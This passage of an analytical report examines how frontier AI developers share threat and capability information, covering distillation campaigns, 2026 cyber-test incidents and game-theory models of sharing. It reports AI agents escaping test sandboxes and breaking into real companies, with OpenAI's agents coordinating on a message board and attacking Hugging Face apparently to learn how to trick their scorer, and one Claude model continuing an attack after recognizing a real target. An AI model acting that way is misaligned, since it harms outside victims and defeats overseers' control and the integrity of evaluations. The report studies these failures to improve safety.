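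Innocent customers can easily outnumber attackers among the matches. Suppose that 1,000 customers use all three developers heavily and ten of them are attackers. A matching system that catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag about 20 innocent customers, twice the number of attackers. The companies then need people to investigate each match, because a company that bans matched accounts automatically will mostly ban innocent customers.

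Shared infrastructure can make other customers look like attackers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so customers there use proxy services that resell access through large pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing attackers' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Someone who used the service to translate documents would leave the same address and payment traces as the attacker, even though they had broken only the rule about location.

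Help Net Security reports that, under the agencies' advice, developers can quietly send suspected operators to less capable models or vary the answers to make them less useful for training. Secrecy makes sense against real attackers, who will open new accounts if they get an error message. But an innocent customer flagged by a false match would be paying for worse answers and, unlike someone whose bank freezes their account on suspicion of fraud, might not know that anything was wrong. If companies share suspicions, other providers could repeat the mistake. Developers could limit the damage by giving shared suspicions an expiry date and requiring each recipient to find evidence in its own logs before acting.

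Indicators also contain information about people. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek by examining the metadata of their requests. The same kind of data could identify a journalist or a patient. The text of requests is even more sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, legal troubles and employers' secrets. A company can usually warn others about an attacker by sharing account details and a general description of the attack pattern, without including anyone's conversations.

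### Distillation, the best-documented case

The most extensive public evidence of developers comparing information about attackers concerns adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Distillation is a common technique in which a developer trains a smaller model on a large model's answers to many questions. The smaller model is cheaper and keeps much of the larger one's ability. Google offers this to its cloud customers. US developers object when someone does it without permission, usually to build a competing model.

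The issue became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that surprised the industry. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made new accusations or figures public.

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs." OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of using increasingly sophisticated tactics to get past OpenAI's defenses and of relying on distillation for a new version of its chatbot, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times.

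Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed the attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies around the world, rather than mainly to Chinese ones.

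Anthropic gave the most detailed description. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
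| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fit its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the company that worried US politicians most, accounted for about 1%. The average account sent fewer than 700 requests over the whole period, so a limit on requests per account would have caught little. Anthropic had to find groups of accounts that shared payment methods, timing or types of request.

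Anthropic also had help from "industry partners", which it said had in some cases seen the same actors and behavior on their own platforms. It wrote that it was now sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. This is about the closest thing to a public example of matching between companies. Anthropic did not name the partners or say which of the three attributions depended on them. All the counts come from Anthropic, and no outsider has publicly checked them.

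Bloomberg revealed in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Forum. The companies wanted to detect attempts, identify who was responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources said the companies shared only a limited amount because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Nobody has published how many accounts the exchange has helped to find.

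### Security or revenue

Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. If a model is good at hacking, a copy could therefore help attackers whom the original would refuse. If the copier releases the weights, anyone can run the copy, and no company can cut off a user who misuses it. The developers and the Forum conclude that stopping distillation protects the public as well as the companies.

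The same work also protects the companies' income. Bloomberg described a fear that imitations would undercut American products on price and take customers. One person familiar with US officials' findings put the loss at billions of dollars in annual profit. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* repeated the estimate as lost revenue rather than profit. No published calculation supports either version. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that distillation attacks don't typically endanger average users and that the risk falls on developers and service providers. That is hard to reconcile with treating the attacks mainly as a public safety problem, though Google also noted that someone might copy a coding model to use it without safeguards.

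Anthropic has a further interest, because its account helps justify the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China that it already favored. It argues, perhaps correctly, that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed, since much of that progress depends on American models and large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

The security concern can be valid even if developers also have a commercial motive. Banks lose money to fraud, and they still do a public service when they warn each other about it. How much distillation adds to the abilities of Chinese models matters more than the motive. Chinese developers would release powerful open-weight models with weak safeguards even without copying anyone. If distillation adds only a little to those models' abilities, stopping it would protect American sales far more than it would protect the public. If Chinese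 developers can't keep up without it, stopping it would keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer.

When Bloomberg published its report, the three American companies had pointed to the volume of suspicious requests but had not shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. Volume shows how hard a company is trying to copy a model but not how much it gains, since the training might have gone nearly as well with other data. The best evidence for dependence in Anthropic's account is that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently considered the newest outputs valuable, but the switch doesn't show how much they improved its model.

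### What the US government added

On April 23, 2026, the White House took up the companies' complaint in a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser. He accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) summarizes him as saying that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Both statements can be true if the copies do well on popular tests but worse at harder work. In that case, the security danger is smaller than the test scores suggest.

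RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reports that the administration planned to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them develop good detection practices and look for ways to hold foreign groups accountable. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the plan was unlikely to frighten Chinese developers much. Intelligence could still help American developers defend themselves, since officials may be able to see who pays for a proxy network when the developers see only its accounts.

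The joint advisory of September 2026 went much further than the developers had. It named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. The three agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the real cost of the data DeepSeek had taken from American models.

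The agencies infer the companies' dependence from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, so their conclusion has the same weakness as the developers' argument from volume, though they may also have secret evidence. Some of the published details are careless. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. This is a reason for caution about the finer claims, but it doesn't undermine the main accusation, which matches what several developers have reported separately.

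The advisory also suggests that sharing between companies had not stopped the copying. It says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, about two months after Bloomberg reported on the exchange through the Forum and almost four months after Anthropic announced that it was sharing indicators. By mid-2026, Z.AI had also collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. The exchange may still have made copying slower or more expensive, but no one has published figures showing this.

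*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese AI companies. It also describes a way of copying models that shared indicators would have trouble detecting. Companies can buy records of other people's conversations with a model instead of questioning it themselves. The developer's logs then contain only the original users' accounts, with no trace of the buyer to match against the indicators.

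## Sharing dangerous capabilities and incidents in testing

News of a dangerous capability is the hardest information to share under the Forum's agreement, because a single result can be a safety warning, a trade secret and a hazard. Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, without human help. Other developers need to know, because their next models may be able to do the same and their test environments may not contain them. But sharing the result reveals the developer's progress to its competitors. The test records may also include working attacks on software that thousands of companies use, so a leak could help criminals.

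A developer that removes everything secret or dangerous from a capability finding may have little left to share except that its model has become good at hacking. A fraud warning, by comparison, stays useful after a bank removes its own name. The Frontier Model Forum hopes to use its exchange to share tools and resources that are too hazardous to publish. Sharing privately reduces the hazard but does less to protect trade secrets, because the recipients are the sender's competitors.

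### How much to reveal

A developer can choose how much of a finding to share. The ratings in this table are rough because nobody has published a record of capability warnings that could confirm them.

| What the sender reveals | Use to the recipient | Commercial value to a competitor | Danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a model has crossed a threshold | Knows to test its own models for the ability | Moderate: learns that the ability is achievable and who has it | Low |
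| A score, with the test settings | Can compare its own model and estimate how soon it will catch up | High if the model is unreleased | Low |
| The test method | Can measure its own models directly | Low to moderate: saves the cost of building a test | Depends on the tasks |
| The full finding, with transcripts | Can reproduce the result and look for the same causes | Highest: may reveal how the sender trains its models | High |

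Telling other developers that a model has crossed a capability threshold takes little effort, but they can easily misread the news. Each developer writes its own thresholds, so one company may treat an ability as critical when another does not. The news may still be enough for a developer whose model is a few months behind, because that developer then knows what to test for.

A score is more precise, but it depends heavily on how the developer ran the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromises the infrastructure around it during the same kind of test, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging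 Face* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that OpenAI gave some of the agents far more computation for reasoning than its customers can get. A competitor that received a score without knowing these settings might mistake a less demanding test of its own model for evidence that the model was safer.

Test methods are probably the best thing for both sides to share, because the recipient gets a result for its own model and the sender reveals little about what its model can do. But tests become less useful as models improve. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that many models now score so highly on public cyber tests that the results are no longer a good measure of improvement. Tests can also be dangerous to run. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its creators suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible. A developer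 that shares such a test should include what it knows about unsolvable tasks and explain how securely the recipient has to run it.

Sharing full findings helps other developers the most but also puts the sender at the greatest disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one such finding from OpenAI's investigation. During a training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and they sometimes earned rewards for it. Any developer that trains agents in a similar way could check for the same problem, but the finding also describes how a leading company trains its models.

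Companies have differed on which details are useful to share and which are dangerous. OpenAI's 37-page report on the breach contains no code, while Hugging Face's account includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, according to Forlini. After similar incidents of its own, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the organizations its models had attacked.

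### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Information about competitors' capabilities can also change how strictly a developer guards its own models. Strong safeguards delay releases and block some legitimate customers. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, and a stricter developer accepts these drawbacks without preventing much harm.

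Some safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks, cover what a developer may do when another developer has weaker safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in an area if another developer has a highly capable system there without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a system exists and judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

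To apply this clause, OpenAI has to know what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. OpenAI can test a released model for both, as it did with Anthropic's models in 2025. For an unreleased model, OpenAI depends on what the competitor tells it.

A developer that wrongly believed a competitor had weak safeguards might lower its own, and the competitor might then do the same. The competitor could prevent this by confidentially describing its real safeguards. However, it has a reason to overstate them, because developers that believe the description will keep spending on strong safeguards of their own. The recipient would need test results or an outside reviewer to rely on the description.

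Anthropic made a similar comparison when it defended Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5. If every developer compares itself with what others have released, the least careful release can lead them all to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this decline but not prevent it, because a third company could take OpenAI's lowered safeguards as its own starting point.

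Hacking ability is especially hard to judge in this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that developers must also weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders. Two developers could therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether to restrict it. They also can't simply settle the question between themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back development at set capability levels face serious antitrust questions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

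### Who learned about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws without human help. The result, which mattered to every other developer, appeared in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks.

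Competitors, officials and the public could all read the system card on the same day. Anthropic also worked with trusted security specialists through Project Glasswing, which is meant to help them find and fix flaws before attackers do, and published an initial update on May 22. Governments could also get information through CAISI, since many developers have voluntary channels to it. Meserole mentions all of these in his June 4 testimony, but he does not mention any earlier warning from Anthropic to the other members of the Forum. The exchange is confidential, so Anthropic may still have given one.

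An early warning would have been valuable because at least one competitor was close behind. On April 30, 23 days after the system card, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's complex simulated networks. OpenAI had almost certainly done most of the training before the system card came out, so the card was too late to affect how OpenAI built the model and left little time to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic's first internal results would have been more useful to OpenAI, but they were also more commercially sensitive.

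Meserole told the House subcommittee that the latest capabilities "should not have come as a surprise." In early 2025, researchers had forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Agents had also been finding previously unknown software flaws for almost two years. One found a flaw in the database SQLite in the summer of 2024, and researchers at Berkeley used the leading models of spring 2025 to find 15 more. Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by August 2025. But Meserole said policymakers had been relatively unaware of the trend.

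He is right that anyone could have seen where capabilities were heading. But officials who protect hospitals and water systems also need to know which company will have the capability first and in which month, and they can't learn that from a trend. The rise from 80% to 93% also looks larger when expressed as a drop in failures, from about 20% of tasks to 7%. SWE-bench Verified is only indirect evidence about hacking, because it tests software engineering.

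Meserole's own point about saturated tests weakens his argument as it applies to the future. Once every strong model scores near the maximum, public scores no longer show how fast capabilities are growing, and officials have to rely more on what developers tell them privately.

### Four developers' models break into real companies

Between July and September 2026, four of the Forum's six members disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cyber tests. These containment failures also provided information about the models' capabilities, because they showed what the models would do once they reached the internet. All four developers had signed the Forum's agreement more than a year earlier, so they had a formal channel for sharing this information with one another.

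| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | Notice to victims | Notice to other developers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents online from July 8; Hugging Face breach July 11–13 | Alert July 19; link to Hugging Face July 20 | July 20 | None on record before publication | July 21 |
| Anthropic | April onward | July 23–24 | July 27; two of three reached by July 30 | None on record directly from Anthropic before publication | July 30 |
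| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None on record from Meta | About August 5 |
| Google | May | Unclear; contractor told affected developers in late July | Given, date unclear | None on record from Google | September 18 |

In OpenAI's case, about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

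The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. This is an unusually well-documented case of two companies matching threat indicators, and the matching took less than a day once they shared their findings. However, Hugging Face was a victim outside the Forum, and the comparison began only because a separate alert had led OpenAI to search its own systems.

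OpenAI published its first account on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organizations. In one incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

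The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's system and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was not. A newer research model realized it had reached a real system and stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It later reported a fourth incident.

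Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer with the same rate that reviewed 10,000 runs would have only about a 35% chance of seeing at least one, and could conclude that its tests were safe. This estimate treats the runs as independent, which they weren't, since four of the six break-ins came from a single test scenario. But some developers will still miss events this rare unless another developer reports them, which is a strong reason to share findings.

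All three of Anthropic's original incidents involved Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for several developers. Its test environment had internet access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. Meta and Google had used the same contractor. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people familiar with the matter who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to August 5. Meta's statement, which Huo (2026) called "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, left other developers with little to learn from.

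Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google confirmed this only on September 18, after a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google had told the companies involved and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not announced the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped before doing further damage.

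Other developers would want to know why Gemini stopped when Opus 4.7 did not, but public accounts differ. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini stopped after realizing it had reached real companies. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* reports that it stopped after confirming it had access. Google's Heather Adkins said the model had believed the sites were part of its test, which fits the second explanation better. Gemini's training may be worth copying if it recognized its mistake, but other developers have much less to learn from it if it stopped because it thought it had finished the task. Google's safety staff could privately tell them why it stopped without releasing anything dangerous.

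### Whether any warning arrived in time

No public record shows one developer privately warning another in time to prevent a breach. OpenAI's public post of July 21 had the clearest effect of any warning. It came too late to prevent Anthropic's incidents, but it led Anthropic to find them and suspend its tests within two days.

Irregular came closest to passing on a private warning. It says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on July 27 and says neither company knew of the open internet connection before Anthropic's review. Irregular therefore probably told Google and Meta in the last days of July, around the time Anthropic published its own account. Anthropic's competitors apparently learned of its discovery through a supplier they shared, about two months after Google's incidents.

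The main problem in the Irregular cases was that nobody had noticed the incidents, which better communication could not have fixed. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and Google's in May. If Anthropic had spotted the first break-in within days and told Irregular, the contractor might have closed the connection before it tested Gemini. Instead, nobody noticed the break-in for about three months.

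At OpenAI, by contrast, people had seen warning signs well before the breach. Around May 26, an internal team observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed cyber tests on July 7. It later admitted that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board. Staff had not made this clear to them, so they were poorly placed to warn other companies.

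On July 6, a day after finding the compromised server, OpenAI did send one quick warning, reporting the software flaw involved to JFrog, which makes the software. Security teams have an established routine for telling a vendor about a flaw, but no comparable one for telling a competitor that their agents have begun leaving messages for one another. Still, the Forum's argument that near misses should be shared through voluntary channels applies well to such a case. A warning on June 27 would have given other developers 24 more days to search their records. It could not have prevented the incidents of April and May, but it might have exposed them sooner.

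The available evidence weakly suggests that OpenAI did not warn other Forum members privately, but it may have, and neither side would have had much reason to publicize it. Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 and mentions no earlier notice. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details, though they may have worked for companies outside the Forum. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

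A fast warning may also be wrong about the cause. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts from OpenAI. They concluded in late August that the agents could already produce the required answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the attack as a search for solutions. A developer that relied on the July explanation might have hidden its test answers more carefully and left its agents with the same incentive to deceive the scorer.

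## Why developers withhold information

A developer that warns its competitors bears the burden of the warning, while the competitors get most of the benefit. It may share anyway if it expects useful warnings in return. The small model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate when that expectation is enough to keep an exchange going.

### A simple model of the exchange

Suppose that N companies each find one warning per period, such as a new jailbreak. A company that shares its warning loses c, which includes staff time, legal risk and the advantage it gives competitors. Each of the other companies gains b. If all of them share, each receives N − 1 warnings and has a net gain of (N − 1)b − c, so the group gains from sharing whenever (N − 1)b is greater than c.

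In a single period, though, no company has a reason to share. It receives the others' warnings whether or not it sends its own, so withholding saves it c. Every company faces the same choice, so none of them share and they all miss the benefits of sharing.

Companies that expect to meet again have more to lose. Suppose everyone can see when a company withholds, and the exchange then ends for good. Let δ be the weight that a company places on the next period, from 0 if it ignores the future to nearly 1 if it values the next period almost as much as this one. A company that always shares earns (N − 1)b − c every period, which is worth [(N − 1)b − c] / (1 − δ) in total. A company that withholds earns (N − 1)b once and nothing afterward. Sharing pays at least as well if

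c ≤ δ(N − 1)b.

With six companies, a benefit of 1 to each company from every warning it receives (b = 1), and a discount factor of 0.8 per period (δ = 0.8), the exchange lasts as long as sending warnings costs each company no more than 4 per period. At a cost of 4.5, the exchange fails, even though each company would still gain 0.5 per period from it. Those gains have a total discounted value of 2.5, while a company can get 5 by taking everyone's warnings once and sending none.

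This calculation includes only the companies' gains. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon mostly harms people outside the industry, so sharing could benefit the public even at costs above 5, where the companies as a group would lose.

### When one company finds most of the flaws

The companies in this example are equals, but some real developers have much larger security teams than others. Suppose one leader finds 3 warnings per period and the other five companies find 0.2 each. The leader loses 3c by sharing everything and receives only five times 0.2, or 1, in return. It shares only if 3c is at most 0.8, so c must be below about 0.27. The other five would keep sharing at much higher values of c, because they receive far more than they send.

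If the leader loses 1 unit of value for each warning it shares, it would lose 3 by sharing all three and the others would gain 15, but it would still refuse to share them all. It might share some, because it would accept a loss of up to 0.8 per period to keep receiving the others' warnings. That equals 0.8 warnings per period, or about a quarter of what it finds. An exchange that insists on full disclosure could therefore get less from its best member than one that accepts partial disclosure.

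The model may even overstate the leader's incentive to share, because it assumes that every warning is equally useful to every company. The prompt injection competition suggests that the developer with the most robust model gains the least from others' warnings. A leader may still share out of concern for the public, or because a disaster at a competitor would bring regulation for everyone.

### When withholding is hard to see

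The threat to end the exchange works only if others find out about the withholding. If they notice a withheld warning with probability q, sharing lasts when

c ≤ qδ(N − 1)b / (1 − δ + qδ).

For six equal companies with the same values as before, the limit falls as follows.

| Chance that others notice | Highest cost at which companies still share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
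| 1% | 0.2 |
| 0% | 0 |

At zero, the companies are back in the single-period case. Each can withhold every time without losing anything, however much it values the future.

Silence is also ambiguous. In the model, each company finds one warning per period, so a company that sends nothing must be withholding. Real security teams find flaws irregularly, so a quiet company may have nothing to report. If members ended the exchange whenever a company went quiet, they would soon do so by mistake, but if they tolerate silence, a company can withhold warnings unnoticed. Sometimes the truth comes out only months later, as with Gemini's break-ins.

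### Reasons to withhold even when sharing is free

Economists studied this problem soon after the first ISACs opened. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. They concluded that the companies will share nothing unless someone changes their incentives, even though sharing has no direct cost in the model.

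In the simplest version of the model, a company can replace its own research with what it receives. Suppose each company would spend $10 million on its own. If both share half of what they learn, each can cut its spending to about $6.7 million and stay just as safe. But if only one stops sharing, it still receives half of what its partner learns and needs to spend only $5 million, while the partner has to go back to spending $10 million. Withholding saves the company money because its partner has to do more of the research. Similarly, if a developer regularly sends jailbreaks to a competitor, the competitor may shrink its red team and have fewer to send back.

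Gordon and colleagues also show that sharing can leave a company slightly less secure. In one of their numerical examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The company saves more than the increase in its expected losses. That is harmless if the company bears all the losses from a breach, as the model assumes. An AI developer doesn't bear all the losses from a jailbreak, so it could save money while the public takes on more risk.

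The model also leaves out rivalry by assuming that neither company profits when the other suffers a breach. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes rivalry and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its two companies choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then compete on price. Shared information may leak and drive customers away, but customers also have more confidence in companies that cooperate on security. If this gain in confidence is large enough, each company shares more when the other does, and sharing increases with company size and product similarity. A company that commits to sharing before its competitor does can also lead the competitor to share more.

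In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share nothing if news of cooperation makes customers more worried about the whole industry. Customers can't see the results of the Forum's exchange, so it isn't clear that they reward AI developers for taking part. Sharing is also less attractive in the model when it lowers a competitor's cost of serving each customer, because the competitor can then cut its prices. A method for running safety filters more cheaply could have this effect, since developers run such filters on huge numbers of requests.

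Shared information can leak. According to Gal-Or and Ghose, the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT/CC in January 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability reports to potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker obtained CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

### How well cybersecurity exchanges perform

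Organizations join information-sharing groups more readily than they contribute to them. InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and American businesses, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003. Yet in a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% notified no one.

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a US government program that passes threat indicators between federal agencies and private organizations, had a similar problem. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the program had gained participants and was sharing more indicators, but that their quality had improved little, which it attributed partly to how few participants contributed any (DHS OIG, 2020). DHS OIG (2022) again found more participants and limited progress on quality.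 Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the inspector general's finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats."

The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA, which runs the program, partly blamed a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. An exchange that depends so heavily on one contributor is in much the same position as the six companies with one leader. Free-riding would explain the low contributions, but so would neglect, since the inspector general found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

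Studies of threat feeds, the lists of indicators that companies buy or exchange, give a better idea of what recipients gain. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses, including some from an exchange run by Facebook. Of the addresses that scanned other computers for weaknesses, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did more than 97% of those linked to botnets, malware, exploits or spam. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found little more agreement between two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 attacker groups that both tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators matched.

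Such a small overlap suggests that each participant has much to learn from the others, so b could be large, but it also makes withholding hard to notice. If each of five other companies has a 3% chance of independently finding the same flaw, at least one will find it about 14% of the time. Even if every such match exposed the withholding, the highest workable cost in the model would fall from 4 to about 1.8. The overlap may be larger for AI developers, because jailbreaks transfer between models and attackers target several companies.

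Delays reduce the value of a warning. When the same indicator appeared in two commercial feeds, one vendor had it about a month later than the other on average. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers about 6 million shared records from 2014 to 2023. About 72% of malicious web addresses appeared there at least as early as on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. Signatures for recognizing malware files arrived much more slowly, although other research has found that 54% of malware samples are active for only a day. An attacker's account details can become useless just as quickly, but a warning about a jailbreak probably stays useful for longer, since developers need time to retrain a model.

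Many records were also of poor quality. Jin and colleagues found that about 38% of records from individual providers were duplicates and that 19% of entries on attackers contained errors. Only 0.09% of indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect the attack automatically. Li and colleagues found that 21 of 47 feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, which a company could not block without disrupting its own staff. If half of all warnings are useless, the average benefit b falls from 1 to 0.5 and the limit on c falls from 4 to 2.

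### What the remedies change

A narrow scope mainly raises b, because recipients spend less time on warnings they can't use. It can also lower c by keeping the most commercially sensitive material out. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, who cared more about saving their analysts' time than about seeing every threat, which supports the Forum's case for a selective exchange. *Helping hands*, a study of a volunteer community that shared threats related to COVID-19, offers more direct evidence. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the web domains on the community's blocklist, but only 25.1% of those that concerned COVID-19. The specialized part was therefore the most valuable, but it made up only a few percent of the list, because the community had drifted toward ordinary phishing and other abuse.

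Anonymous submission lowers the part of c that comes from embarrassment. Vance, Lowry and Wilson, in *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems*, describe systems that separate security data from the organization that supplied it, at fairly low cost. Surevine's *Countering the cyber threat through trusted and secure cross domain collaboration* argues that anonymity encourages partners to share more, though Surevine sells software for this purpose. But Jisc's *Information sharing learning from social networks* (2016) points out that recipients find it harder to trust a warning from an unknown source, which lowers b. Anonymity also hides who has contributed nothing. If it cut c from 4.5 to 3 but reduced the chance of noticing a non-contributor to 10%, the companies would still stop sharing. In a group of only six members, anonymity may not even hide the sender, since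 a transcript can reveal whose model produced it.

A neutral host can solve part of this problem by checking a warning, removing the sender's name and vouching for its quality. This lowers c without reducing b as much. The host can also privately count each member's contributions and notice members that never send anything, but it can't see what a company keeps in its own files. Jisc notes that vouching for sources takes a well-funded central body, which is one reason ISAC membership can be expensive. It also describes a cheaper option, borrowed from social networks, in which recipients rate what they receive and contributors build a reputation without giving their names.

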